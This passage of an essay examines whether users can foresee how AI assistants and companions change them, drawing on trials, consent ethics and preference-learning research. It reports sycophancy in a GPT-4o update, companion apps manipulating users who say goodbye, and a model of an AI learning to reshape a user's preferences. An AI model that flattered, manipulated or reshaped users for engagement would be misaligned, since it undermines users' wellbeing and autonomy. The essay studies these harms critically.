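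Reports like these work partly because they reflect things a forecaster forgets to imagine. In an experiment from Walsh and Ayton's *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (2009), people received a prize and then did a tedious task. People who knew only about the prize made poor forecasts, apparently because they overlooked how the task would make them feel. People who knew only how an earlier participant had felt made accurate ones. AI's slow side effects, such as Hanna no longer having lunch with other students, are as easy to overlook as the tedious task.

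However, people give such reports too little weight when they also know something about the experience. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people, almost all students, to imagine living with kidney disease for a year. Some read about dialysis, some learned that ten patients rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average, and some got both pieces of information. Those who saw only the rating made the forecasts closest to 6.5, and those who read only about dialysis made the gloomiest. Nobody in the study developed the disease, so the researchers treated the ten patients' average as the right answer.

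Reports about AI are also less reliable than reports about a speed date, because many are made too soon. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the friendly versions started out more engaging than the others but lost most of that lead within a month, so a review written on the first day would have overstated the difference.

Another problem is that dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 students start using a chatbot. Forty become 10 points less lonely and keep using it, while sixty become 5 points lonelier and cancel. The average benefit across all 100 is (40 × 10 − 60 × 5) / 100 = 1 point, but anyone who surveys only the remaining users will find a benefit of 10. Leaving out former users could also make a chatbot look worse than it is, because some people may quit when they no longer need it. This may be true of some of the Character.AI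 users who had quit by the time Zhang and colleagues surveyed them again.

Even a careful user can't tell Hanna how lonely she would have been without the chatbot. To estimate that, Hanna needs the results of a randomized trial, ideally one with students who are also new to a city. The forecasters in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long companion experiment didn't see earlier users' ratings, so it's unclear whether seeing them would have helped.

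### Trial periods and breaks

A free week would show Hanna how the chats feel, but it could mislead her about how much she'll use the chatbot later. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave over 200 chess students an AI tutor for 12 weeks. Students who could ask for help whenever they wanted did so about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game in the last, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. A forecast based on the first week would have predicted less than half the final week's use.

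A trial period can also change the person judging it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* suggests this, since it found a shift towards choosing AI. If Hanna wants to keep the chatbot after a month, that may be partly because using it has changed her. She could guard against this by writing down before the trial what would make the subscription worth keeping, such as seeing friends at least as often as before.

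A break after long use is more informative about dependence, because it can show Hanna how hard it is to stop and what she does with the time instead. In the two-week deactivation trial of ChatGPT users by Zhao and colleagues, nearly one in five of those who completed it had used AI at least once, despite blocking software and a bonus for staying off.

Hanna couldn't measure an effect as small as the one in that trial by taking a single break. She might also take it during a quiet fortnight, when she would have seen more of her friends anyway. Tossing a coin to decide which of two similar fortnights to spend without the chatbot would at least stop her from picking the easier one.

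Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with emotional manipulation, which makes it harder to stop using them. These responses sometimes increased the user's activity after the goodbye as much as 14-fold, according to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025).

A break may also change what people expect to miss, as it may have for the Facebook users who deactivated their accounts. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether their participants got better at predicting the effects of AI.

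### Testing oneself without AI

In the chess trial, all the students received automatic tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group also had a button for requesting more help. Students with the button played better during training. But when the researchers tested everyone without AI, these students had improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. The gap was still there weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Because both groups trained with AI, the trial shows the harm from unlimited help rather than from AI tutoring in general.

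Only an unaided test could have shown these students how well they played on their own. The Middlebury students who judged AI's effect well had also just been tested without it. This is only indirect evidence that self-testing helps, because the researchers didn't assign some people to test themselves regularly and compare their forecasts with those of people who didn't.

A useful self-test also has to be long enough. If Hanna's accuracy at dose calculations has slipped from 90% to 80%, she would on average get 16 out of 20 questions right instead of 18, a difference that luck alone often produces. On 100 questions, a drop from 90 to 80 would be much less likely to come from luck alone. She could answer ten questions every other day over a few weeks. It also helps to wait after studying before testing, because she may forget by the exam what she still remembers on Monday evening.

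Self-testing suits skills with clear right answers. Hanna can't set herself 100 questions on whether she still knows how to comfort a friend.

### Warnings and reminders

Warnings might improve forecasts by telling people about effects they hadn't considered. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, explicit warnings about flattery did not reduce its influence, but they made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again (effect sizes of 0.15 and 0.11). A plain banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Explicit warnings may therefore deter a few people from using a flattering chatbot without protecting those who continue, although the researchers measured intended rather than actual use.

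Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could backfire. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher, argues in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them. Reminders could also distress people who depend on it for support. She bases her argument on related research, not a trial of reminders.

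Warnings about particular replies may work better than a permanent banner. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each chatbot reply for problems such as flattery, overconfidence or invented facts. The extension recorded problems for one week without showing them to the 45 participants, all frequent chatbot users, then displayed problems in the second week.

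Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of potential harms, but their behavior didn't clearly change. The extension flagged 43.2% of replies in the first week and 43.9% in the second, so people don't seem to have steered their chatbots towards better replies. The study had no control group, and participants earned a bonus for rating the warnings, so they were probably more attentive than ordinary users would be. Many of the flags were also debatable. In an earlier check, the AI model and the researchers agreed on whether a conversation had any problem in only 75% of cases, though an independent human did no better.

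Break reminders respond to the length of a chat rather than its content. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI began showing them to ChatGPT users during long sessions. No published trial seems to have tested whether they reduce use. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), the company says it measures success by return visits rather than session length. Someone who replaced one long chat with four short ones would see fewer reminders but might spend just as much time on ChatGPT.

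A summary of past use would more directly correct Hanna's forecast of half an hour a day, but she hasn't used the assistant yet when she subscribes. The provider could instead show her how much time other new users spent on it in their first week and in their sixth month.

### Setting limits in advance

Some people expect to be tempted and restrict themselves beforehand, for example with a time limit or a study mode that gives hints instead of answers. Economists call these tools commitment devices, and they appeal mainly to people who foresee their own lapses. In the invented example of Hanna's evening chats, if she didn't know about her present bias, she would expect to stop after 30 minutes and see no point in a 30-minute limit. If she did know, she would expect to continue for 40 minutes and might ask for the limit.

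Even then, she would probably choose one that is too weak. When the limit takes effect after 30 minutes, her net gain from ignoring it for one more minute is the starting value, minus 30 for the minutes already spent, minus the 10 points at which she counts the next day's cost:

- her forecast: 50 − 30 − 10 = 10 points
- in December: 80 − 30 − 10 = 40 points

She also failed to foresee how much her tastes would change, so the temptation is four times as strong as she expected. A lock just annoying enough to outweigh the 10-point gain she expected won't stop her.

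Commitment devices can leave people worse off. John's *When Commitment Fails* shows in a theoretical model that people who only partly foresee their lapses sign up for contracts with penalties too small to deter them, so they lapse anyway and pay the penalty.

Commitment devices for other technologies have had some success. *From Distraction to Dedication* (Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell, 2023) reports a field experiment in which an app that helped university students stay off their phones in class improved their focus and attendance. But many people don't use such tools when they are available. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025), only about a quarter of players used voluntary limits on their play.

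Strict limits generally reduce screen time more than weak ones, but people are more likely to abandon them, according to *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023). The paper cites research on HabitLab, a tool meant to help people reduce screen time. Its users tended to start with difficult restrictions and drift to easier ones, while wrongly expecting to return to the difficult ones.

The evidence on AI use is mixed. Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026), in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, asked 217 programming students to write rules for their own AI use and review them after their midterm exams, which they took without AI. A rule might be to spend 30 minutes on an error before asking AI for an explanation. Nobody enforced the rules. Of the 185 students who completed the final review, 58% said the exercise had changed how they thought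 about AI, but some had dropped their rules under pressure. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether the exercise reduced AI use or improved learning.

A better forecast wouldn't have been enough for the chess students. They said in interviews that they knew too much help would hurt their learning, yet they used it more and more. Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests, though the trial didn't test either idea. It also didn't test whether students would choose such limits, because the researchers decided who got the button.

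A badly chosen limit can also do harm. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study economics. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, some had to read alone for the first ten minutes, and the rest had no AI. The researchers had predicted that reading first would work best. But students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Students who had to wait sent the tutor a burst of questions as soon as they got access, which may have disrupted their studying.

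This may be compatible with the chess result. A supervised 25-minute session leaves little time for a habit to form, whereas the chess students' requests more than doubled over 12 weeks. In the economics experiment, the benefits of AI were also concentrated among students who said they rarely procrastinated. A limit that slows AI use might still help a student who puts off work until the night before it's due.

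### A study to test the forecasts

To find out how well people predict AI's effects, researchers could recruit people who are thinking of subscribing to an assistant. Before anyone is assigned to a group, participants would predict how much they would use the assistant, and what their loneliness, unaided test scores and sources of advice would be with and without it. They would make these predictions for one, six and twelve months ahead, and the researchers would measure the outcomes on those dates.

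Instead of paying people to avoid AI for a year, the researchers could give a random half of the participants a free subscription and the other half its value in cash. Suppose 80% of the first group and 30% of the second use the assistant regularly, and their average loneliness ends up differing by 0.05 standard deviations. If the offer affects loneliness only by getting people to use the assistant, the effect on the people it persuaded is:

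0.05 / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.10 standard deviations

Detecting the 0.05 difference would take 6,400 people per group, or 12,800 in total, by the rule of thumb of 16/d² per group. That is feasible, since the French trial of AI conversations had 12,365 participants (Fortune, 2026).

Keeping participants for a year may be harder than recruiting them, as it was in the Character.AI surveys. Researchers do sometimes trace people after a trial, as in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed up with participants a year after a five-week experiment. A new study would have to pay people well to return, including those who had stopped using the assistant.

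A second round, with new participants, could test whether seeing earlier users' results improves forecasts. Everyone would make a forecast, and then a random third would see the first round's results, including those of people who had quit. Another third would see reviews from satisfied users, and the rest would see nothing. Everyone would then forecast again before the researchers assigned subscriptions. If people who had seen the full results forecast more accurately than the others, providers could show such results on their sign-up pages.

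The assistant will probably have changed by the time the first round's twelve-month results are ready, so the second round would measure the effects again. This would test whether results from last year's assistant are still a useful guide for someone subscribing to this year's.

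## Is consent meaningful when users cannot foresee the change?

Hanna agrees to use the chatbot when she subscribes, but she may be wrong about what a term of evening chats will do to her. If she is, it's unclear how much her agreement can justify. Doctors and medical researchers have faced this problem the longest, because they often ask people to agree to things whose results nobody can foresee.

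### What informed consent requires

Doctors used to decide what was best for their patients. During the twentieth century, informed consent replaced this with the idea that patients should be in charge of their own care, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The standard account, which owes much to Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, has four main conditions:

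- disclosure: the doctor tells the patient what matters to the decision, such as the risks
- understanding: the patient grasps what the doctor has told her
- voluntariness: nobody forces or manipulates her into agreeing
- capacity: she is able to make this kind of decision

She must also actually give permission. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial understanding, not complete understanding, which no patient has.

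Of the conditions for consent, Hanna's mistaken forecast most threatens understanding. She may know that the chatbot is software, what it costs and that the company stores her chats, yet wrongly believe that it will probably make her much less lonely. The mistake matters because that belief is her main reason for subscribing. It doesn't show that she lacks capacity, since competent adults often make such mistakes, and it doesn't make her choice involuntary. Disclosure fails only if the company knew something important and didn't tell her.

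However, patients validly consent to uncertain outcomes. Suppose a surgeon tells a man that an operation relieves knee pain in 80% of patients. He feels sure it will work for him, but it doesn't. His forecast was wrong, but his consent was valid because he knew the odds and accepted them. By the same reasoning, Hanna could validly consent to the chatbot and still end up lonelier, as long as she knew how likely that was.

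### Can anyone state the odds?

Nobody can yet tell users the odds that a year of AI use will change them in a particular way. Most trials have lasted a few weeks, and they mainly report averages. If a chatbot makes its users 1 point lonelier on average, it could be making everyone 1 point lonelier, or making one user in 20 lonelier by 20 points and leaving the rest unaffected. A user might accept the first risk but refuse the second.

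Kirk and colleagues estimated that friendly versions of the AI led one additional user in 20 to want it more while liking it less. This is the nearest thing to odds of such a change, but it relies on a narrow measure of wanting.

Even good statistics might not apply to Hanna. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives an example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one can't rely on the 50% figure, and neither can someone who hasn't decided. Hanna has the same problem with results from British adults whom researchers paid to chat, because she doesn't know whether lonely students in a new city respond differently.

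People can also consent when nobody knows the odds. The first volunteers to take a new drug give valid consent if the researchers tell them plainly that the long-term effects are unknown. An AI company could likewise tell users that trials of companion chatbots have lasted only weeks, that most found no lasting relief from loneliness, and that nobody has tested a year of use. But drug volunteers also have an ethics committee that reviewed the study and doctors who watch for harm, and Hanna has neither of these protections.

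It's reasonable to expect a company to share what it knows about its own chatbot, even if its customers don't need to understand everything a surgical patient should. Hanna's move to a new city will probably change her more than the chatbot will, and nobody asked for her informed consent to that. But no company designed the city to keep her talking or has records of how thousands of earlier arrivals behaved.

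Bad forecasts also weaken one of the arguments for leaving the decision to Hanna. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* explains that people usually know their own goals and values best, so they tend to do better when they choose for themselves. If Hanna is wrong about the effects, knowing her own goals will help her less. But that doesn't mean someone else should choose for her. In METR's programming trial, the experts' forecasts were further off than the programmers'. And many people think Hanna has a right to run her own life even when she runs it badly.

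### An argument that no information would be enough

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, even perfect statistics would leave something out. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that change people in two ways. They teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and they change her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues roughly as follows:

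1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, then picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. People deciding whether to have a child are expected to base the decision largely on what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what having a child is like before having one.
4. A childless person therefore can't estimate how good or bad it would be for her.
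5. She therefore can't rationally choose to have a child on this basis, and she can't rationally choose to stay childless on it either.

The man with the bad knee knows what it would mean for his pain to stop, so he only needs to know how likely each outcome is. Paul's prospective parent also needs to know how good or bad each outcome would be for her. Even if she could guess, having the child might change the preferences she based her guess on.

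Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reject the fourth step. They imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet" that gives people an experience they have never had. Thousands of customers have tried it, and all valued it highly. A newcomer doesn't know what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to think she'll be glad she went in. People can also learn how good an experience is by watching others have it, or from similar experiences of their own. A kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children already knows something about whether he would like being a father.

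Paul finds it strange to base such a decision on statistics. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of survey results. Paul thinks Sally is ignoring her own feelings. Dougherty and colleagues reply that Sally has learned something about which life would satisfy her own preferences. Their reply seems right for Hanna too. If Hanna reads that few students became less lonely with a chatbot and changes her mind, she is still pursuing her own goal of being less lonely.

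But evidence about AI companions is much messier than the reports from the closet. Some users say a companion saved them and others regret using one, and none of them can observe how they would have felt without one. Dougherty and colleagues accept that messy evidence and changing preferences make such choices hard, and deny only that the novelty of the experience adds a special difficulty.

### Choosing for a person whose values will change

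Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about the problem of changing preferences. In a 2021 piece of the same name for Open for Debate, he thinks of a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the whole group, so it should give some weight to the other selves' values.

Suppose Hanna knew that the chatbot would leave her with fewer friends. In September, she rates that life at 40 out of 100 and life without the chatbot at 60. If she subscribes, her values will change, and by December she'll rate life with the chatbot at 70. If she doesn't subscribe, her values will stay the same. Let w be the weight of her September self, and ignore her earlier selves. Subscribing is the better choice if

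40w + 70(1 − w) > 60

This is true only if w is less than one third. Pettigrew allows the present self a little more weight than future selves, and that would rule out subscribing.

The answer also depends on how likely her values are to change. Suppose there's only a 50% chance that they will, and that otherwise she would still rate life with the chatbot at 40 in December. Her December self's expected rating is then 55, so subscribing scores between 40 and 55 whatever the weights and never beats 60. Pettigrew's method therefore needs the same missing statistics as the medical approach, plus weights that he doesn't fully specify.

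According to the encyclopedia entry on transformative experience, Paul also objects that Pettigrew's method treats Hanna's future self like another person whose interests she must balance against her own, even though the December Hanna is supposed to be her. Paul's other objection is that the method assumes a 70 from one self means the same as a 70 from another.

### Is daily chatbot use transformative?

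For most people, a chatbot is probably not transformative in Paul's sense. Hanna can find out in 15 minutes what a chat is like, but not what it is like to have relied on a chatbot for a year. The average changes that researchers have measured are also modest, and a slightly greater interest in AI companionship does not amount to a new set of core values.

Some people change a great deal. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman, who had never been in a relationship or even had a teenage crush, said her companion had taught her what it was to love someone. If that is accurate, it fits Paul's description well. But Chen and Hiniker recruited participants partly through online communities for companion users, so the interviews can't show how common such changes are.

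Even these relationships developed gradually. Another woman went from chatting for about two hours a day to chatting from morning until she fell asleep. Carel and Kidd (2020), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences build up over a long time. Human love often does too, over many coffees and dinners that aren't transformative individually.

Gradual change should make consent easier, because Hanna can stop at any point. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching big decisions this way, for example by living with someone before marrying them. But Hanna's standards may change along with her habits. She skips one evening with friends in October and doesn't much mind, then skips two in November and minds even less. She could approve of every step and still end up with habits she would have rejected in September.

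### Being glad afterwards

A user's later happiness with the change may not settle whether their consent was meaningful, because the change may have shaped the preferences they judge it by. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed a similar test for "nudges", which steer people towards an option without removing the others. A nudge passes if the people affected would judge themselves better off. But Sunstein (2017) acknowledges in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* that the test may give no single answer when the nudge itself shapes what people prefer afterwards.

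Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a man who prefers to stay childless until the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad it happened. If the test is whether he approves of the nudge afterwards, it passes, but only because it changed the values he judges it by. Users could likewise approve of a chatbot's effect on them only because it had made them fond of chatbots.

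Later approval can be a bad reason for a choice even when it is sincere and predictable. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She knows she would love whichever child she had and wouldn't want to swap it for another. So if she became pregnant now, she would later be glad she hadn't waited, but that doesn't give her a reason to do it.

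Regret doesn't prove that consent was invalid, either. One of the men Chen and Hiniker interviewed used an AI partner to cope with exam stress and partly wished it had never happened. He may have understood what he was doing and chosen badly.

A user's approval of a change counts for more when it comes from learning than when it comes from having fewer options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unconsciously adjust them to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the options return. If Hanna says in December that she no longer cares about going out, but happily goes when someone invites her, she had only got used to not being invited. If she has plenty of invitations and still prefers the chatbot, her preference is harder to dismiss.

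Elster's distinction helps us interpret the accounts of young adults who told Chen and Hiniker that AI romance had raised their standards for human partners. One woman's former boyfriend hadn't listened to her, but her chatbot did, and she now looks for someone who will. This looks like learning, because she has experienced both and can give a reason that would make sense to someone who had never used a chatbot.

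Other changes are more worrying. One man had come to want a partner who was "a little more obedient", although he knew this wasn't realistic. Another used the chatbot Grok as a perfect model and found that it made real people's flaws stand out. The woman who had learned about love from her companion said she could now accept a marriage without love, because she had already had her ideal relationship. Her case is closest to an adaptive preference. She might feel differently if she fell in love with someone she could marry, but the researchers didn't follow participants over time. The interviews also can't show that AI caused any of these changes.

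A user also can't approve a change on behalf of the other people it affects. One woman said her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim". She didn't think this was a big problem, but he might.

### Consent that can be withdrawn

Patients can usually withdraw their consent, and people in medical research can leave a study. Hanna can cancel too, so her agreement in September doesn't bind her in December. Her forecast matters less as a result, because she can judge the chatbot by how things are going rather than by what she expected.

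The right to leave protects users only if they are able to leave. Their attachment may grow even as they enjoy the chats less, as happened to some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Of the 16 people interviewed, seven had broken up with their AI companion, and five of those had gone back. One woman said being without hers felt "like taking drugs".

Returning to an AI companion doesn't prove that someone has lost control, since people also return to friends and former partners. One man who came back after about a year said he was lonely and would need his companions less if he had a fuller social life. The problem is clearer when someone wants to stop and can't. One participant called her relationship an addiction and said she was trying to break away. Her continued use is poor evidence that she still consents, and it may not be voluntary even if her decision to sign up was.

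Users can also lose their understanding later. Four of the 16 participants wondered or firmly believed that their AI companion could somehow exist beyond the screen. One man imagined waking up in his companion's arms after he died. A user who comes to believe that her companion can exist beyond the screen no longer understands what she is using, even if she did at first.

The company can also change the product after the user has agreed to use it. One woman's companion, which ran on Claude, began refusing intimate conversations after a safety update. Another participant lost a long conversation when her app stopped opening it. The updated companion may be safer, but a user who consented to the old version hasn't automatically consented to the new one. Being free to leave also does little for someone who wanted to keep the companion or conversation she had.

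### What companies must tell users

New York and California both have laws about AI companions. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. This opening notice is not required more than once a day, but operators must repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues. They must also have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts.

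California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Operators must also publish their procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts and warn that the chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

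Neither law requires a company to tell adults what months of use might do to them. California's warning about minors comes closest, but it doesn't have to name specific effects. The annual reports will count emergency referrals but not people who slowly became lonelier. Both laws also exclude some tools for work and research, so these notices wouldn't warn a programmer that she might lose a skill.

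Hanna already knows that her chatbot isn't human, so a notice every three hours wouldn't correct anything she has misunderstood, and it's doubtful whether such reminders help. One man in the interviews said it felt really bad to be reminded mid-conversation that he was talking to an AI. Lawmakers can't make companies disclose odds that nobody has measured, but they could require them to say that the long-term effects are unknown.

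### Why minors are different

Children may lack the capacity to consent. In medicine, parents usually give permission for a young child's treatment, and doctors often seek the child's agreement as well. California's law gives minors extra protection, but only when a chatbot's operator knows that the user is a minor. The operator must then disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user by default at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them.

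A parent who gives permission has to make an even harder forecast than Hanna does, because the child's values are still forming. The child's later approval is also weaker evidence. Hanna can compare her December views with fairly settled ones from September, but a teenager whose first idea of romance comes from a chatbot has no earlier standard to compare it with. In a survey that Chen and Hiniker cite, about one in five American high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI.

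People can still face this difficulty after they turn 18. Several of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had little or no experience of human relationships when they began a relationship with an AI. The law treats them as adults who can decide for themselves, but they were still working out what they wanted from a partner.

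## Should assistants be designed around what users say they want?

AI assistants already reflect what users wanted, because companies train them partly on users' ratings and consult ratings again when deciding which version to release. If users can't foresee how an assistant will change them, this process may produce assistants that people like at first but wouldn't have chosen if they had known the effects.

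### How ratings shape an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. The main steps are:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text, and train it to imitate good replies from people or other models.
2. They give the model a prompt, have it write replies, and score each reply.
3. They adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
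4. Staff test the new version, and a small share of users try it. The company looks at their thumbs up and thumbs down, which version they prefer, and how they use it.

The score in the second step combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Users' opinions therefore affect both training and the decision to release.

A lot depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6, but if it makes up half, the flattering reply does, 7.5 to 6.5.

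A thumbs up records how one user felt about one reply when she read it. Nobody asked her to predict how the reply would affect her later, and the training data don't include what happened to her afterwards. Two ways of answering Hanna's pharmacology questions could get equally good ratings even if only one leaves her able to work out doses alone by the third month. Training on those ratings would reinforce both equally.

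A developer could use early ratings to predict later effects only after measuring over a long period how closely the two are related. Even early ratings of how engaging an assistant is can mislead, as they did for the friendly versions in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

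OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it's unclear how much of the flattery they caused.

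Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to trust the users and released the update. It began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

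Feedback from users also helped OpenAI notice the problem that weekend, so the episode doesn't show that companies should ignore users. People who had used the new version for a few days could judge its general manner, which is hard to do from a single reply. Neither kind of feedback would have revealed a harm that took three months to appear.

Some users were devoted to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. People protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

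Many of these users had months of experience with the model, so their opinions were much better informed than a first rating. Some may have lost a real source of comfort or a tool that suited the way they worked. Others may have become attached to a model that did them no good. Both groups had reason to protest, so the protests can't show how many people were in each.

### When usage misleads designers

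A company can also infer users' preferences from what they do instead of asking them. Economists call these revealed preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that relying on them can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have been hoping the host would move the bowl.

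Their mathematical model is about social media, but it can also describe a chatbot. It divides a user into an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and treats the thoughtful side's wishes as what she really wants. After each reply, there is a probability q that her thoughtful side still has something to gain from the next one. There is also a probability p that the reply tempts her impulsive side, and then she continues whether or not it's worthwhile. Let v be the average value of a reply while she still has something to gain, and W the value of what she could have done with the time. Then:

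average replies per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that she wanted. The second covers the extra replies she reads because she can't stop. Here are some invented examples with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Design | q | p | Replies per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
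| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More useful | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The second and fourth designs both produce sessions of ten replies, so the company can't tell from session length that the second doubles Hanna's benefit and the fourth eliminates it. If the company made the replies any more tempting, her thoughtful side would expect a loss and she would stop opening the app. The company would see her usage rise steadily until she suddenly quit.

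Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only how tempting its content is, the design that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. But temptation can help if it comes with more value. A joke might keep Hanna revising for ten more minutes, and she might be glad it did. People also differ in what tempts them, so a design that suits Hanna could trap someone else.

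In this model, the thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions. This supports OpenAI's stated policy of judging ChatGPT by return visits. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, however small, and someone who opens the app out of habit isn't making a thoughtful decision.

The model also assumes that using the app doesn't change what people want. If months of chatting change Hanna's tastes, a company has to decide which tastes to serve as well as how to measure them.

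### Assistants that change what users want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when an AI can change the preferences it is judged by. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first, so seeing one is worth −100 to him, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100. The total is positive from the third theory onward, so an AI trained to maximize it would learn to convert Bob, even if its developers never intended that.

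The scores alone can't show that this is wrong. They could be the same if the AI had instead played jazz to Bob and he was glad to have acquired a taste for it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers can't always identify the right standard from the mathematics.

Hanna's case can show how the choice of standard reverses a ranking. Suppose she could use a companion that encourages long chats or a coach that keeps chats short and suggests seeing people. In September, she values an hour of chatting at 1 point and an hour with friends at 3. The companion would reverse these values by December, while the coach would leave them unchanged. Her typical week in December would score as follows:

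| | Hours chatting | Hours with friends | Score by her September values | Score by the values the companion creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 8 | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| Coach | 2 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| No assistant | 0 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

The coach is better by her September values, but the companion is better by the values it creates. A company that surveyed users in December would conclude that the companion was the better product, because companion users would score their lives at 26 and coach users, who would still have their September values, would score theirs at 20.

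Carroll and colleagues show that common training methods already favor particular versions of the user, usually without anyone having decided which. A system that recommends videos based on each click serves the user as she is when she clicks. Training on ratings that people give after reading a reply comes closer to serving the user as she ends up, so it can reward an AI for winning her over by any means, including flattery.

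Another approach is to learn a user's preferences at the start and keep working towards them. This would favor the coach, but it could also hold people to wishes they have outgrown. In another of the researchers' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. He finds that he dislikes the life, but the AI continues to push him.

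OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has a related problem. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period can reveal regret that takes time to develop, for example when people get tired of clickbait. But it also gives a system more time to benefit from changing its users, as in Bob's case.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each can either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Under one of the cautious standards, an AI may act only if every version of the user would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. Hanna's companion fails this test because it scores 14 by her September values, compared with 18 for no assistant. The coach passes because it scores 20 by her September values, compared with 18 for no assistant, and 12 by her other values, compared with 6. But if the coach took even one hour a week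 from her time with friends, its September score would fall to 17 and it would fail too.

### Five ways to judge an assistant

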